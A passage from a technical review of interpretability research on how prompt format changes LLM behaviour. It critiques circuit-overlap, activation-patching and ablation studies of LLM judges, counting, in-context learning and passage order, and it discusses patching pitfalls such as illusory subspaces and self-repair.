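### Intersecting the two circuits

Feldhus and colleagues traced a rating circuit and a classification circuit on the same data. They defined the shared core as the intersection of the two circuits, and the format-specific parts as the remainder of each:

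$$C_{\text{shared}} = C_{\text{rate}} \cap C_{\text{class}}, \qquad C_{\text{rate only}} = C_{\text{rate}} \setminus C_{\text{class}}$$

On the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, with 200 edges per circuit, the paper reports 17 attention heads, of which 3 are shared, 9 are specific to rating and 5 to classification. But its appendix lists 7 classification heads, which would make the total 19.

The locations of these heads fit the proposed order poorly. If the formatters used the shared core's judgement, most of them should come after it. But the shared heads are in the last three layers, 45 to 47, and all nine rating heads come earlier, eight of them between layers 6 and 26. The heads alone cannot rule out this order, because the core also includes MLPs in earlier layers. However, the model also begins preparing a numerical answer about halfway through. On every grammar-rating prompt, Feldhus and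 colleagues found activity patterns in the MLPs from layer 25 onwards that signal a number as the next token.

Whether a head counts as shared also depends on the task and the cut-off. On sentence similarity, the same model had ten shared heads, four of which counted as rating-specific on the grammar task. The shared core for grammar grew from 28 components with 50 edges per circuit to 177 with 1,000. Each smaller core necessarily lies within the larger ones, because the top 50 edges are always among the top 1,000, although Feldhus and colleagues take this as a sign of stability. More informatively, the three late heads already appear with 50 edges on grammar, entailment and similarity.

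The circuits also reveal less about format than their names suggest. Both prompts in each pair have the same format, so a component that makes the model output a digit is in neither circuit if it acts the same way on good and bad sentences. The "format-specific" heads carry the judgement in one format but not measurably in the other, and the parts that respond to the format itself may be elsewhere.

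Circuits for largely unrelated tasks also often overlap. Feldhus and colleagues found that circuits for different judgement tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared roughly 49% to 62% of their components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found an average overlap of 56% between circuits for six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and science questions. The two studies used different models and cut-offs, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, an overlap of this size is weak evidence for a mechanism specific to judgement.

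### Ablating the shared core

A component that the model needs for almost everything would appear in both circuits even if it had no special role in judgement. To test for this, Feldhus and colleagues set to zero the components that recurred in the cores for grammar, entailment and similarity, then tested the models on general knowledge. As a control, they removed the same number of heads and MLPs at random from outside the core, in three separate trials.

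In four of the five models, removing the core did less damage than the random removals on every test but one. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on medical questions fell from 78% to 48% after the core was removed, and to 20%, about the level of guessing, after random removals. But on simple fact completion, removing the core lowered the same model's score from 44.7% to 4.7%, almost as low as the 3.4% after random removals.

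The controls matched the number and type of components but not their depth, and removing some MLPs does much more damage than removing others. In Qwen2.5-14B, the core contained only two MLPs. After random removals, accuracy on medical questions averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Removing the core may therefore look harmless partly because some random sets included an MLP that the model needed.

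Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Removing its core lowered accuracy on medical questions from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% in the control. Feldhus and colleagues call this model *entangled*, because its core also supports other abilities. Removing only the three late shared heads lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points on medicine, algebra and physics, while removing three random heads had almost no effect. Removing the shared heads hardly affected fact completion or questions with yes/no and true/false answers. Perhaps these heads help the model choose among several listed options, which would be useful in both ratings and multiple-choice exams.

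Feldhus and colleagues also report that judgement collapses without the core, but their appendix describes a different kind of ablation for this result. They replaced the activations on one edge after another with values from the corrupted prompt, for which the correct judgement is the opposite. This shows that the edges carry the judgement, but the result is not directly comparable with the effect on knowledge of zeroing whole components. A fair comparison would zero the same components, then matched random ones, and measure both judgement and knowledge each time.

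Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit when they used one common attribution method, and by 5.4 points more when they used a second. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Attention heads and whole MLPs may therefore be too coarse to isolate a mechanism for judgement.

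### Moving a judgement between formats

Feldhus and colleagues tested the proposed split more directly with a cross-format transfer. They saved the core's activations from a prompt with an expected rating above 4, copied them into a classification prompt that would normally get a negative answer, and counted how often the answer flipped to the positive label. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped, rounded to the nearest whole number, with an asterisk marking results from 26 or fewer pairs.

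| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100* | 92* | 15 | 0 | 25* |
| Entailment | 99 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Similarity | 100 | 5 | 50 | 97 | – |
| Reviews | 66 | 31 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 100 | 41 | 8* | 5* | 22* |

Qwen2.5-7B gives the clearest support for a shared judgement. It switched to "Yes" or "Entailment" on nearly every pair in four tasks and never answered "5", so the transfer didn't simply impose the rating format. But across all models, the flip rate exceeded 90% in only 6 of the 24 combinations and was below 10% in 11.

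Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the output parts. On entailment, for example, they argue that three labels compete and the transferred signal spreads among them. But Qwen2.5-7B flipped almost every time on the same three labels, while Gemma-3-27B never flipped on grammar, where the only choices are yes and no. The average probability of "Entailment" in Gemma-3-27B also stayed at 8.0% after the transfer, though a signal that reached the output and spread over three labels should have raised it at least slightly. They acknowledge that the core's activations might be specific to the rating format in these cases, but consider this less likely.

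Even the successful transfers need another control. All the donor prompts had high ratings, so the flips could also have come from activations that push the model towards a positive label regardless of the judgement. Copying activations from low-rated prompts would test this. If the activations carry the judgement, they should leave a "No" in place and turn a "Yes" into a "No".

Transfer in the opposite direction also had limited effects. When Feldhus and colleagues copied activations from positive classification prompts into rating prompts, the expected rating rose on most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations. But the most probable rating reached 4 or 5 on fewer than 7% of pairs in all but two combinations. In Gemma-3-27B, the average expected rating moved by no more than 0.02 on any task.

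A related experiment is stronger evidence for a format-specific judgement. Feldhus and colleagues averaged the differences in core activations between high-rated and low-rated prompts to get a direction, then added it to the activations during other tasks. A direction from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's expected rating on entailment from 2.75 to 4.94. A direction from yes/no similarity prompts did not reliably raise similarity ratings, even though the task was the same. The expected rating fell in two models, barely changed in two and rose by less than half a point in Llama.

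Feldhus and colleagues count this failure as support for separate output parts. But a direction that represented the judgement itself should work for both yes/no questions and ratings. The results are at least as consistent with a direction that represents something like "give a high number", which would transfer between rating tasks but not from yes/no questions to ratings.

### Counting repeated words

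Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, proposes a similar split for a simpler task and a more cosmetic change of format. The task is to count how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten copies separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-3B answers 14, but answers correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the words. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 with all of these separators, while Qwen2.5-3B and 7B count the space-separated list correctly.

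Venkatesh used the *logit lens*, which applies the final unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to find where the wrong number appears. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top number changes from 12 to 8 at the MLP in layer 14. In Llama-3.2-3B, the MLP in layer 22 first writes 14, layer 24 removes it and the MLP in layer 26 brings it back. This last MLP's output favours the wrong answer over the right one by 1.75 logits when the separator is a space, but favours the right answer by 2.1 to 4.1 logits with the other separators. This connects a cosmetic format change to a particular late component more directly than the judge study does.

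The evidence that this MLP overwrites a *correct* count is weaker. Venkatesh trained linear probes to predict the count from the residual stream, and in Llama-3.2-1B they were almost perfect from the first layers onwards. But in the training prompts, lists with more copies of the word were always longer, so the probes may have detected the list's length instead. Lists of equal length with different numbers of apples would separate the two. The logit lens also doesn't show a correct count in Llama-3.2-1B, since the top number entering layer 14 is 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top number entering layer 26 is 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, which is correct only for the first.

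Ablation results are also mixed. Zeroing the layer-14 MLP in Llama-3.2-1B left the answer at 8 for ten words but changed it from 8 to 16 for twelve and fifteen words. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh compared zero ablation of the layer-26 MLP with mean ablation. The shifts in the table measure how far the logit difference moved towards the right answer.

| Copies in list | Answer, zero ablation | Answer, mean ablation | Shift, zero | Shift, mean |
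|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.75 | 2.62 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 2.38 | 5.88 |
| 10 | 14 | 11 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 | 4.12 | 5.38 |
| 12 | 14 | 13 | 5.00 | 5.88 |
| 15 | 14 | 14 | 1.50 | 1.88 |

Both ablations moved the model toward the right answer at every length, so the MLP contributes to the error. Mean ablation worked better, but the mean came from lists of different words, a format in which this model answers 11 when there are ten. Mean ablation therefore partly patches in activations from another format, and the right answer for eleven copies may come from the error the model makes in that format. Neither ablation produced 10 for ten copies, so if the network had already computed the correct count elsewhere, removing this MLP was not enough to make the model output it. Venkatesh ran the mechanistic analysis on single prompts, so the details may differ with other wordings.

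### When shared parts imply a stable judgement

Overlapping circuits show that a model uses some of the same parts in both formats, but not that those parts produce the same judgement. A head in both circuits could carry a high score for an item in one format and a low score for the same item in the other. The intersection also doesn't account for token positions, so the head might perform a different function in each format.

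Overlap between two tasks' circuits does not reliably predict whether one circuit can perform the other task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports a node overlap of 0.58 between a circuit for naming a capital's country and one for naming an item's category. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness score of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also found that overlap and cross-task performance led to different conclusions, and argues for measuring both.

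Researchers could apply the same functional test to judges. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes how to run one task with another task's circuit. Researchers give the model the clean prompt and replace the activations on every edge outside that circuit with values from the corrupted run. They then divide the resulting score by the score from the task's own circuit. A judge would answer the yes/no prompt with only the rating circuit intact. Repeating the test with only the shared core intact, and then with only the format-specific parts intact, would show how much each contributes.

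When the model gives ratings, the output stage seems to lose little of the judgement that Feldhus and colleagues could find using a single direction inside the core. They extracted a score from this direction on rating prompts and compared it with human labels. In most cases, the score came close to a probe trained on those labels. But the expected rating from the model's ordinary output correlated better with the labels than this score did in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task.

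Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a much larger loss when models compared two answers. On examples where the better-looking answer was the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time on average. Probes trained on the judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% with measured surface features such as length and position removed. The probes had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is closer to the tasks in the judge-circuit study. In that setting, patches to the residual stream first changed the verdict at 90% to 100% of the network's depth, compared with a median of 58% for comparisons. This late change is hard to reconcile with the idea that the judgement is ready in the middle layers and only needs formatting. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that a judge may not use information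 that a probe can decode.

Items on which the two formats disagree are the most informative. Researchers could use the same method to read the model's internal judgement of each such item in both formats. If the internal scores match while the answers differ, the difference arises when the model turns its judgement into an answer. This would not necessarily mean that the output stage is fragile, because a middling score could produce both a 3 and a "No" if the cut-off for "similar" is strict. If the scores differ, the format has changed the judgement itself. Qwen2.5-7B would be a good model to start with, since its judgements transferred between formats on nearly every pair in four of the five tasks.

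## Format effects spread over many heads and token positions

The judge and counting studies link some format effects to components late in the network. Other effects start much earlier, when the model processes the examples, instructions or passages in a prompt, and may not be due to any single head or token position.

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples, or *demonstrations*, of a task and then a new input. The prompt never named the task, so the model had to infer it. One of the eight tasks was to turn "cat" into "CAT", and another was to turn it into "cat cat". The model scored at least 96% on each task.

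They first tested whether a probe could identify the task from the residual stream. They averaged each task's states at one layer and position, then assigned new states to the task with the nearest average. At the last token of the demonstrations, the probe was right every time from layer 4 onwards. At the first token of the new input, its accuracy rose from 12.5%, which is chance for eight tasks, to a peak of 83% at layer 12.

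Cheng and Zhang then replaced the state at the last demonstration token with the average state from ten prompts for a different task. The model did not switch to the other task at any of the 28 layers. It also still performed its original task perfectly when they replaced the state at layer 14 with zeros or random numbers. The probe could therefore read the task at a position that the model didn't need.

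### Patching many positions together

The result changed when Cheng and Zhang replaced the states at every demonstration token at once. When they patched states from a capitalising prompt into a repeating prompt at layer 8, the model capitalised the new word in 96% of 50 trials. The rate was 94% when they patched only the output half of each demonstration and 0% when they patched only the input half.

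The effect peaked at layer 8 and fell to 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16, but the probe could still read the task perfectly from the last demonstration token at layer 24. By then, later positions had probably already copied what they needed from the demonstrations, so changing the information at that token no longer mattered.

Cheng and Zhang also patched random subsets of the roughly 19 output positions. Averaged over three pairs of tasks, transfer was at most 1% with up to seven positions, 10% with ten and 90% with all of them. They conclude that every position contributes necessary information, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that ablating a single position did no harm. A simpler explanation is that the patched and unpatched positions compete. When ten positions indicate the new task, nine still indicate the old one. In another test, transfer stayed at 33% whether the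 recipient prompt had one demonstration or five, which would be surprising if success required a fixed number of patched positions.

The 96% is also far from typical. Only 7 of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7%, although their full table of pairs averages about 12%. Some of the successes may not be transfers. Patching from capitalising to doubling a number worked every time, but "5" in capitals is still "5", so a model that copied its input would pass. Patching from "repeat the word" to "repeat the word N times" worked every time when N was 2 and never when N was 3 or 4. Cheng and Zhang take this as strong evidence that the states encode the number of output tokens, but when N is 2 both tasks have the same right answer, so a patch that did nothing would also score 100%.

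Most of the other tests used 10 to 20 inputs per pair. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in ten trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. For one control, the text also reports no transfer after shuffling the patched positions, but the table shows 55% for the main pair, compared with 95% in the right order. If the table is correct, much of the transferred information does not depend on which position holds it.

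### The noise test and the full stop

Cheng and Zhang tested which positions the model needs by adding random noise to the activations, with three times their normal standard deviation. Noise at the first token of the new input (the query position) removed 53% to 100% of the model's accuracy in layers 0 to 14, but at most 7% from layer 16 onwards. Noise at the last demonstration token had no effect at any layer. They conclude that the model needs the query position to identify the task but doesn't need any individual demonstration position.

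However, the first token of the new input also begins the word the model has to transform, so noise there would spoil the answer even if the model had identified the task correctly. The noise may also do damage because it is so large. At layer 14, replacing the same state with an average from another task left accuracy at 93%.

In another test, the donor demonstrations turned "cat" into "CAT", while the recipient demonstrations also added a full stop ("CAT."). Transfer was 0%. Cheng and Zhang argue that the states must hold a template of the output's format, because an abstract representation of capitalising would have transferred between the two formats.

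The result fits at least as well with the opposite conclusion, that the patched states held only the operation and not the format. Both prompts involve the same operation, so the only visible sign of transfer would be that the model stopped writing the full stop, and the patch didn't change that. The extra full stops may also have shifted the token positions, so the test may not have matched the right states. Some information about the form of the answer does seem to transfer in another task. When two sentiment tasks differed only in their labels, with "positive" and "negative" in one and "good" and "bad" in the other, patching worked in 95% to 100% of trials.

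The single-position tests covered only the last demonstration token, a separator and the first token of the new input. They did not include the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. The results therefore show that a sweep over a few positions can miss a strong joint effect, but they do not show that every single-position patch must fail.

### The same heads at different strengths

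Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied attention heads instead of token positions. They compared instructions such as "The antonym of push is" with lists of examples such as "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:". Accuracy on the same antonym questions differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. This isn't strictly a format effect, because the two kinds of prompt contain different information, though both ask for the same answer.

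They searched for heads whose output names the task. They applied the logit lens to each head and checked whether any of its top ten tokens was on a list of words describing the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse" for antonyms. A head qualified for a prompting style if it passed this test on at least 10% of the prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 produces "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries and capitals that never contains the word "city". When the task is to name a product's maker, the same head produces "companies".

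On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these *lexical task heads* were common to both styles. Yang and colleagues then used patching to test whether the heads have the same effect in both. They averaged each head's output over many prompts, which removes most of the information about any particular answer, and inserted a scaled version of the average into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, but those from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

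The heads' outputs therefore seem largely interchangeable between the two styles. But they recovered from 10% to 90% of performance depending on the task, so other components must also carry task information. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on *function vectors*, a different internal representation of a task, which found that mostly different heads produce these vectors in the two styles.

The researchers attribute many failures to weak activation of the shared heads. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy as they added demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs in failing prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones, some of the answers became correct.

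This last result is causal, but it doesn't show how much of the original failure came from weak heads. All the selected prompts had failed, so any disturbance could only raise their accuracy. Patching in averages from a related task would show how much of the improvement is specific to the original task. Scaling can also push the heads beyond their normal range. In a coding experiment, moderate scaling of the "Python" heads made the model write Python instead of JavaScript 90% of the time, while stronger scaling made it repeat the word "Python". Inserting the successful prompts' unscaled averages would better test whether weak heads caused the failure.

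A prompt can also activate heads for the wrong task. Yang and colleagues gave the model "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended answer was Dodge, the car's maker, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from, so the example fits two tasks. Prompts with such examples activated the maker heads less, and the country heads more, than unambiguous prompts did. Yang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Strengthening the maker heads in these prompts would test whether competition between the two tasks caused the error.

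### How far one state can reproduce a change of prompt

Changing a single state at the last token of the prompt can have a large effect. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images under two different instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" The instructions set different tasks, so the results apply to layout changes only by analogy.

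Write $a_i$ for the last token's state on item $i$ under the first instruction, and $b_i$ for its state under the second. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted a transformation $f$ that turns $a_i$ into an estimate of $b_i$, using the same $f$ for every item. They then measured its success on items left out of the fitting:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert b_i - f(a_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert b_i-a_i\rVert^2}$$

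A value of 0 means the transformation does no better than leaving the state unchanged, and 1 means it predicts the new state exactly. The simplest transformation, a translation, adds the same vector to every state. The next ones add rotation and scaling. The last two are an *affine* transformation, which can mix all the dimensions linearly, and a small neural network. Translation explained the largest share of the change, and the more complex transformations added smaller amounts, mainly in the middle and later layers.

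Translation moves every item equally, so it can't bring texts with the same emotion closer together. The affine transformation was the first to nearly reproduce how the second instruction grouped the items. A small share of the change in the states can therefore greatly affect the answer.

In one patching experiment, Cheng and Kriegeskorte showed the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision an image and asked "What is 2+2?", then patched in transformed states meant to make it count the people in the image. They tested three images for which the real donor states gave the answers 0, 0 and 5. Translation, which shifts all the states equally, gave "two" each time, while rotation with uniform scaling gave the same counts as the real states. In this example, the shift determined the kind of answer the model gave, but the right count also required a change in how the images' states related to one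 another.

Even patching in the real state $b_i$ can fail to reproduce a full run under the second instruction. In one model's prompt, the instruction comes before the text, so the states at the text's tokens already reflect the first instruction. Later layers at the last position still use those states after the patch, and the model can also attend to the first instruction as it generates each later word. A patch in the final layers can easily change the first word of a reply, because little computation remains, but the rest of the reply may go back to following the first instruction.

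This is consistent with the failed patches at demonstration tokens, because attention heads may have gathered information from many positions in earlier layers by the last token of the prompt. An effect can therefore look local or distributed depending on where researchers patch.

### Options that cannot read the passage

Changing only the order of the parts in a reading-comprehension question can change accuracy substantially. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) found that average accuracy across 21 open models with up to 9 billion parameters was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and its options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Since the content was the same, this is closer to a format effect in the strict sense.

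Ok and Lee attribute the gap to the *causal mask*, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. When the options come before the passage, the options' internal states can't depend on the passage. The last token can attend to both, but the option states contain no information about how well each option fits the passage.

They also tested whether the models forgot the options or were unfamiliar with the order. The models hadn't forgotten the options, since they could recall them at least as well when the passage came last. Adding five demonstrations in the worse order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main cause. Flan-T5 models, whose encoder lets every token attend to the whole prompt, had a gap of only 2.3 points between the two orders. BERT-style models had almost no gap either, but they scored near chance in both orders, so their small gap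 does little to identify the cause.

To test the mask directly, Ok and Lee kept the passage first and blocked attention from the options to the passage. Average accuracy fell to 42.5%, below the 54.5% with the passage last, so blocking attention did more than reproduce the effect of the worse order. In the opposite test, they copied the option states from the passage-first run into the passage-last run, from the middle layers onwards, which raised accuracy by 6 points on average. The table averages their results for each model by family, in percent.

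| Models | Passage first | Passage first, attention blocked | Passage last | Passage last, option states patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (6) | 64.5 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen (11) | 71.5 | 31.4 | 55.7 | 64.9 |
| Gemma (4) | 70.3 | 58.8 | 55.9 | 63.4 |

In the Llama models, blocking attention lowered accuracy almost exactly to the level of the worse order, as the mask explanation predicts. But restoring the option states did not help. Perhaps these models process the options in earlier layers than the patch covered, or other states must change as well. In the Qwen models, patching closed more than half of the gap, but blocking attention lowered accuracy in most of them to nearly the 25% expected from guessing. Many of these models apparently depend on that attention in ways unrelated to the order effect.

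When the passage comes last, the mask still lets its tokens attend to the options, so the model could compare the two at the passage positions. Ok and Lee show that current models don't make up for the options being unable to attend to the passage, but the mask alone doesn't explain why. It also doesn't explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was A and 9.9 when it was D, since it hides the passage from all four options equally. A tendency to choose later options when unsure could account for part of that difference.

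Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points without any change to the model's internals. This fits the mask explanation, because the repeated options can attend to the passage. Researchers could run the same test on other format effects where one part of a prompt comes too early to attend to another.

### Which patches would distinguish the explanations

The four studies used different tasks, so their explanations don't directly conflict. For a new format effect, researchers could still tell the explanations apart by changing where they patch and which questions supply the donor states.

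| Proposed cause | Patch that should work | Can the donor be an average over other questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Task information spread over the demonstrations | Many demonstration positions together, fairly early in the network | Yes |
| Weak activation of shared task heads | Those heads, at the strength found in successful prompts | Yes |
| A common shift at the last position | The last token's state | Yes, for the kind of answer |
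| Options unable to read the passage | The option tokens | No, it needs the same passage |

The last column gives the clearest test of the mask explanation. If the options lack information about a particular passage, an average over other passages can't supply it. If such an average works as well as the matching donor, the patch is probably conveying something general, such as which task to perform or that the answer should be a letter. Ok and Lee used matching donors, so their 6-point gain could come from both passage-specific and general information. Patching in option states computed with a different passage would separate the two.

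The other three explanations could describe successive stages of one process, in which demonstrations hold information about the task, shared heads carry it forward, and this changes the state at the last position. To test this, researchers could patch all the demonstration outputs while holding the lexical task heads at their values from the recipient run. If the model no longer switched tasks, the information must normally pass through those heads. If it still switched, there must be another route, and researchers could repeat the test with the heads that produce function vectors.

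## Checking whether a patching result is real

A patch can move an answer towards the donor's without revealing how the model normally produces that answer. The patch may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, other components may hide or exaggerate the effect, or the researchers may have picked the best of many noisy scores. Most of these problems have visible signs, and each can be exposed with a control.

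### States the model would never produce

Patching inserts an activation from the donor run into the recipient run. Each is normal on its own, but the network may never otherwise encounter the combination, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. The clearest sign of this problem is broken text. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct says in some formats that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Copying whole-layer activations from a format where the model answers correctly into one where it answers incorrectly made it produce strings of slashes and the letters "php".

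Misaligned positions are a simpler explanation for the gibberish in Sandoval's patching result than Sandoval's conclusion that the two formats use incompatible representations. A whole-layer patch that covers every position always gives the donor's answer, but the two prompts differed in length, and Sandoval patched only the positions they had in common, counting from the start. One prompt begins with "Q:", so the same position held different words in the two runs.

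Researchers can miss such damage if they score only two answer tokens, so they should also read some full replies. They can catch coding errors by copying the recipient's own saved activations back into it, which should change nothing. They can test for general disturbance by adding a random vector of the same length as the real change.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* illustrates the limits of the random-vector test. In its experiment, the model had to continue patterns of arbitrary words, such as ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. The study averaged the outputs of 29 heads over prompts with ten examples, added the averages into one vector, and inserted it into prompts with no examples. Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length lowered it to zero, so the content of the vector matters. But the study had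 multiplied the vector by 25, and without that scaling accuracy reached only 2%. The heads would not normally produce such a strong signal, so the result is better evidence of what the model can respond to than of what it usually does.

### A direction that works although the model may not use it

Researchers often patch a single direction inside a component, because a head or an MLP may carry several kinds of information at once. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patch changes the recipient's activation $a_r$ only along $v$:

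$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_r + (v\cdot a_d - v\cdot a_r)\,v$$

where $a_d$ is the donor's activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the answer through a direction that the model does not normally use.

Here is an invented component with only two numbers in its activation. The first is 1 in the plain format and −1 in the chat format, but no later component reads it. The second directly raises the score of the right answer, but it is 0 in both formats. The component therefore does not contribute to the format effect. The table shows the result of patching from the plain run into the chat run.

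| What the patch replaces | Activation afterwards | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

In the last row, the donor's value along the direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the recipient's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (1, 1) to the activation. The donor and recipient differ only in the first number, but the patch changes both, and the second number affects the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction *disconnected* and the second's *dormant*.

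Researchers often find directions with *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to look for the direction whose patch has the largest intended effect. In this example, the search would choose the equal mixture, because no other direction would raise the score more. MLPs allow many such mixtures because their hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream they write to, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output.

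Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports from their results that patching a learned direction in one MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%.

That contrast is the main warning sign, so researchers who patch a direction should also patch the whole component. They can then split the direction into the part that later components read and the disconnected part, which those components ignore, and patch only the part that is read. If the effect disappears, as it does in the third row of the table, it depended on the disconnected part. Checking that the patched activation has a normal size does not help, because in the example (0, 1) is exactly as long as the two original activations.

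Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The definition is hard to settle because we could also describe the activation in the two-number example with two diagonal directions, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation differs between the formats along both directions, and both affect the score, but their effects cancel. The component then seems to contain two active mechanisms, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they find cancellation implausible as a general explanation, because almost every MLP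 between two components that communicate a feature would need a pair of cancelling mechanisms.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component doesn't settle every case either. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that, after testing its role in the known circuit, they consider faithful to the model's computation. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, this direction too has a larger effect than patching the whole state. An unusually large effect is therefore a reason to run more tests, but not proof of an illusion. The arithmetic is sound, but researchers disagree about what else is needed to show that the model uses a direction. At a minimum, they should trace which earlier components write to it and which later ones read from it.

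### Redundancy, self-repair and interactions

Patching whole heads can also mislead when several heads influence the same answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave Pythia-1B, a small base model, eight labeled examples of animal descriptions followed by a new description of a dog. When all eight labels were "cat", the model never preferred "dog". With balanced labels, it got about half of the dog items right. Although this is an effect of content rather than format, the study is relevant here because it patched one group of heads after another and reported each step.

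Liu copied head outputs from the balanced run into the all-cat run, starting with the head that had the highest recovery on its own.

| Heads patched | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

No head recovers more than 16.7% alone, so four heads would recover at most 66.8% if their effects added up. Liu calls the recovery beyond that super-additive. But these recoveries measure the probability of "dog", which starts near 0.05, and when a probability is small, each equal increase in the logit raises it by more than the last. Based on the average probabilities Liu gives for a similar patch, the first head adds about 0.9 to the log-odds of "dog", the second 0.7, and the next two about 0.5 each. This is a rough conversion of averages, but later heads add less on that scale, so the heads may not reinforce one another at all.

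A recovery of 129.8% means the patched model favours "dog" more than the balanced run does. Setting all the other components to their balanced-run values as well would bring recovery to 100%, so the other components must offset part of the eight heads' effect in the balanced run. The percentages are therefore not shares of a fixed total, and a set of heads with 130% recovery does not explain the behaviour better than one with 100%.

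Liu set the heads' outputs to zero in the all-cat run to test whether they are necessary for the error. The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary, and that other routes compensate for their loss. However, Liu describes the ablation inconsistently. In the discussion, it covers the top four heads from the patching experiment. In the results section, it covers heads chosen by their direct contribution to the logits, and only one of the two that Liu names is among those four. Zeroing a head also removes only its push towards "cat", while the patch adds a push towards "dog". A fairer test would copy the four heads' all-cat outputs into the balanced run.

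A head can look unnecessary because other heads already supply the same information (*redundancy*), or because later components, such as backup heads, partly compensate after it is ablated (*self-repair*). In both cases, patching the head in has a large effect, but removing it has little effect.

Researchers can measure self-repair by ablating a head twice, once normally and once with all later components held at their original outputs. The second ablation measures the effect of removing only the head's direct contribution. If the normal ablation has a much smaller effect, later components have compensated. To test for redundancy, researchers can ablate the candidate heads individually and then together. The heads are redundant if removing any one has little effect but removing all of them destroys the behaviour.

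A search that tests one component at a time can also miss a mechanism that depends on interactions between components. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best single layer recovered only 6.7% of the gap, but the best five together recovered 89.2%, so discarding layers that recovered less than 10% on their own would have eliminated all of them. Testing pairs and groups guards against this, as does removing one member at a time from a group that works.

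### Choosing the best heads and finding too many good sets

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose none of a model's 1,024 heads has any effect, but random error gives each measured recovery a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest-scoring head will still appear to recover nearly 10%. A recovery that shrinks on new prompts is a sign of this selection effect.

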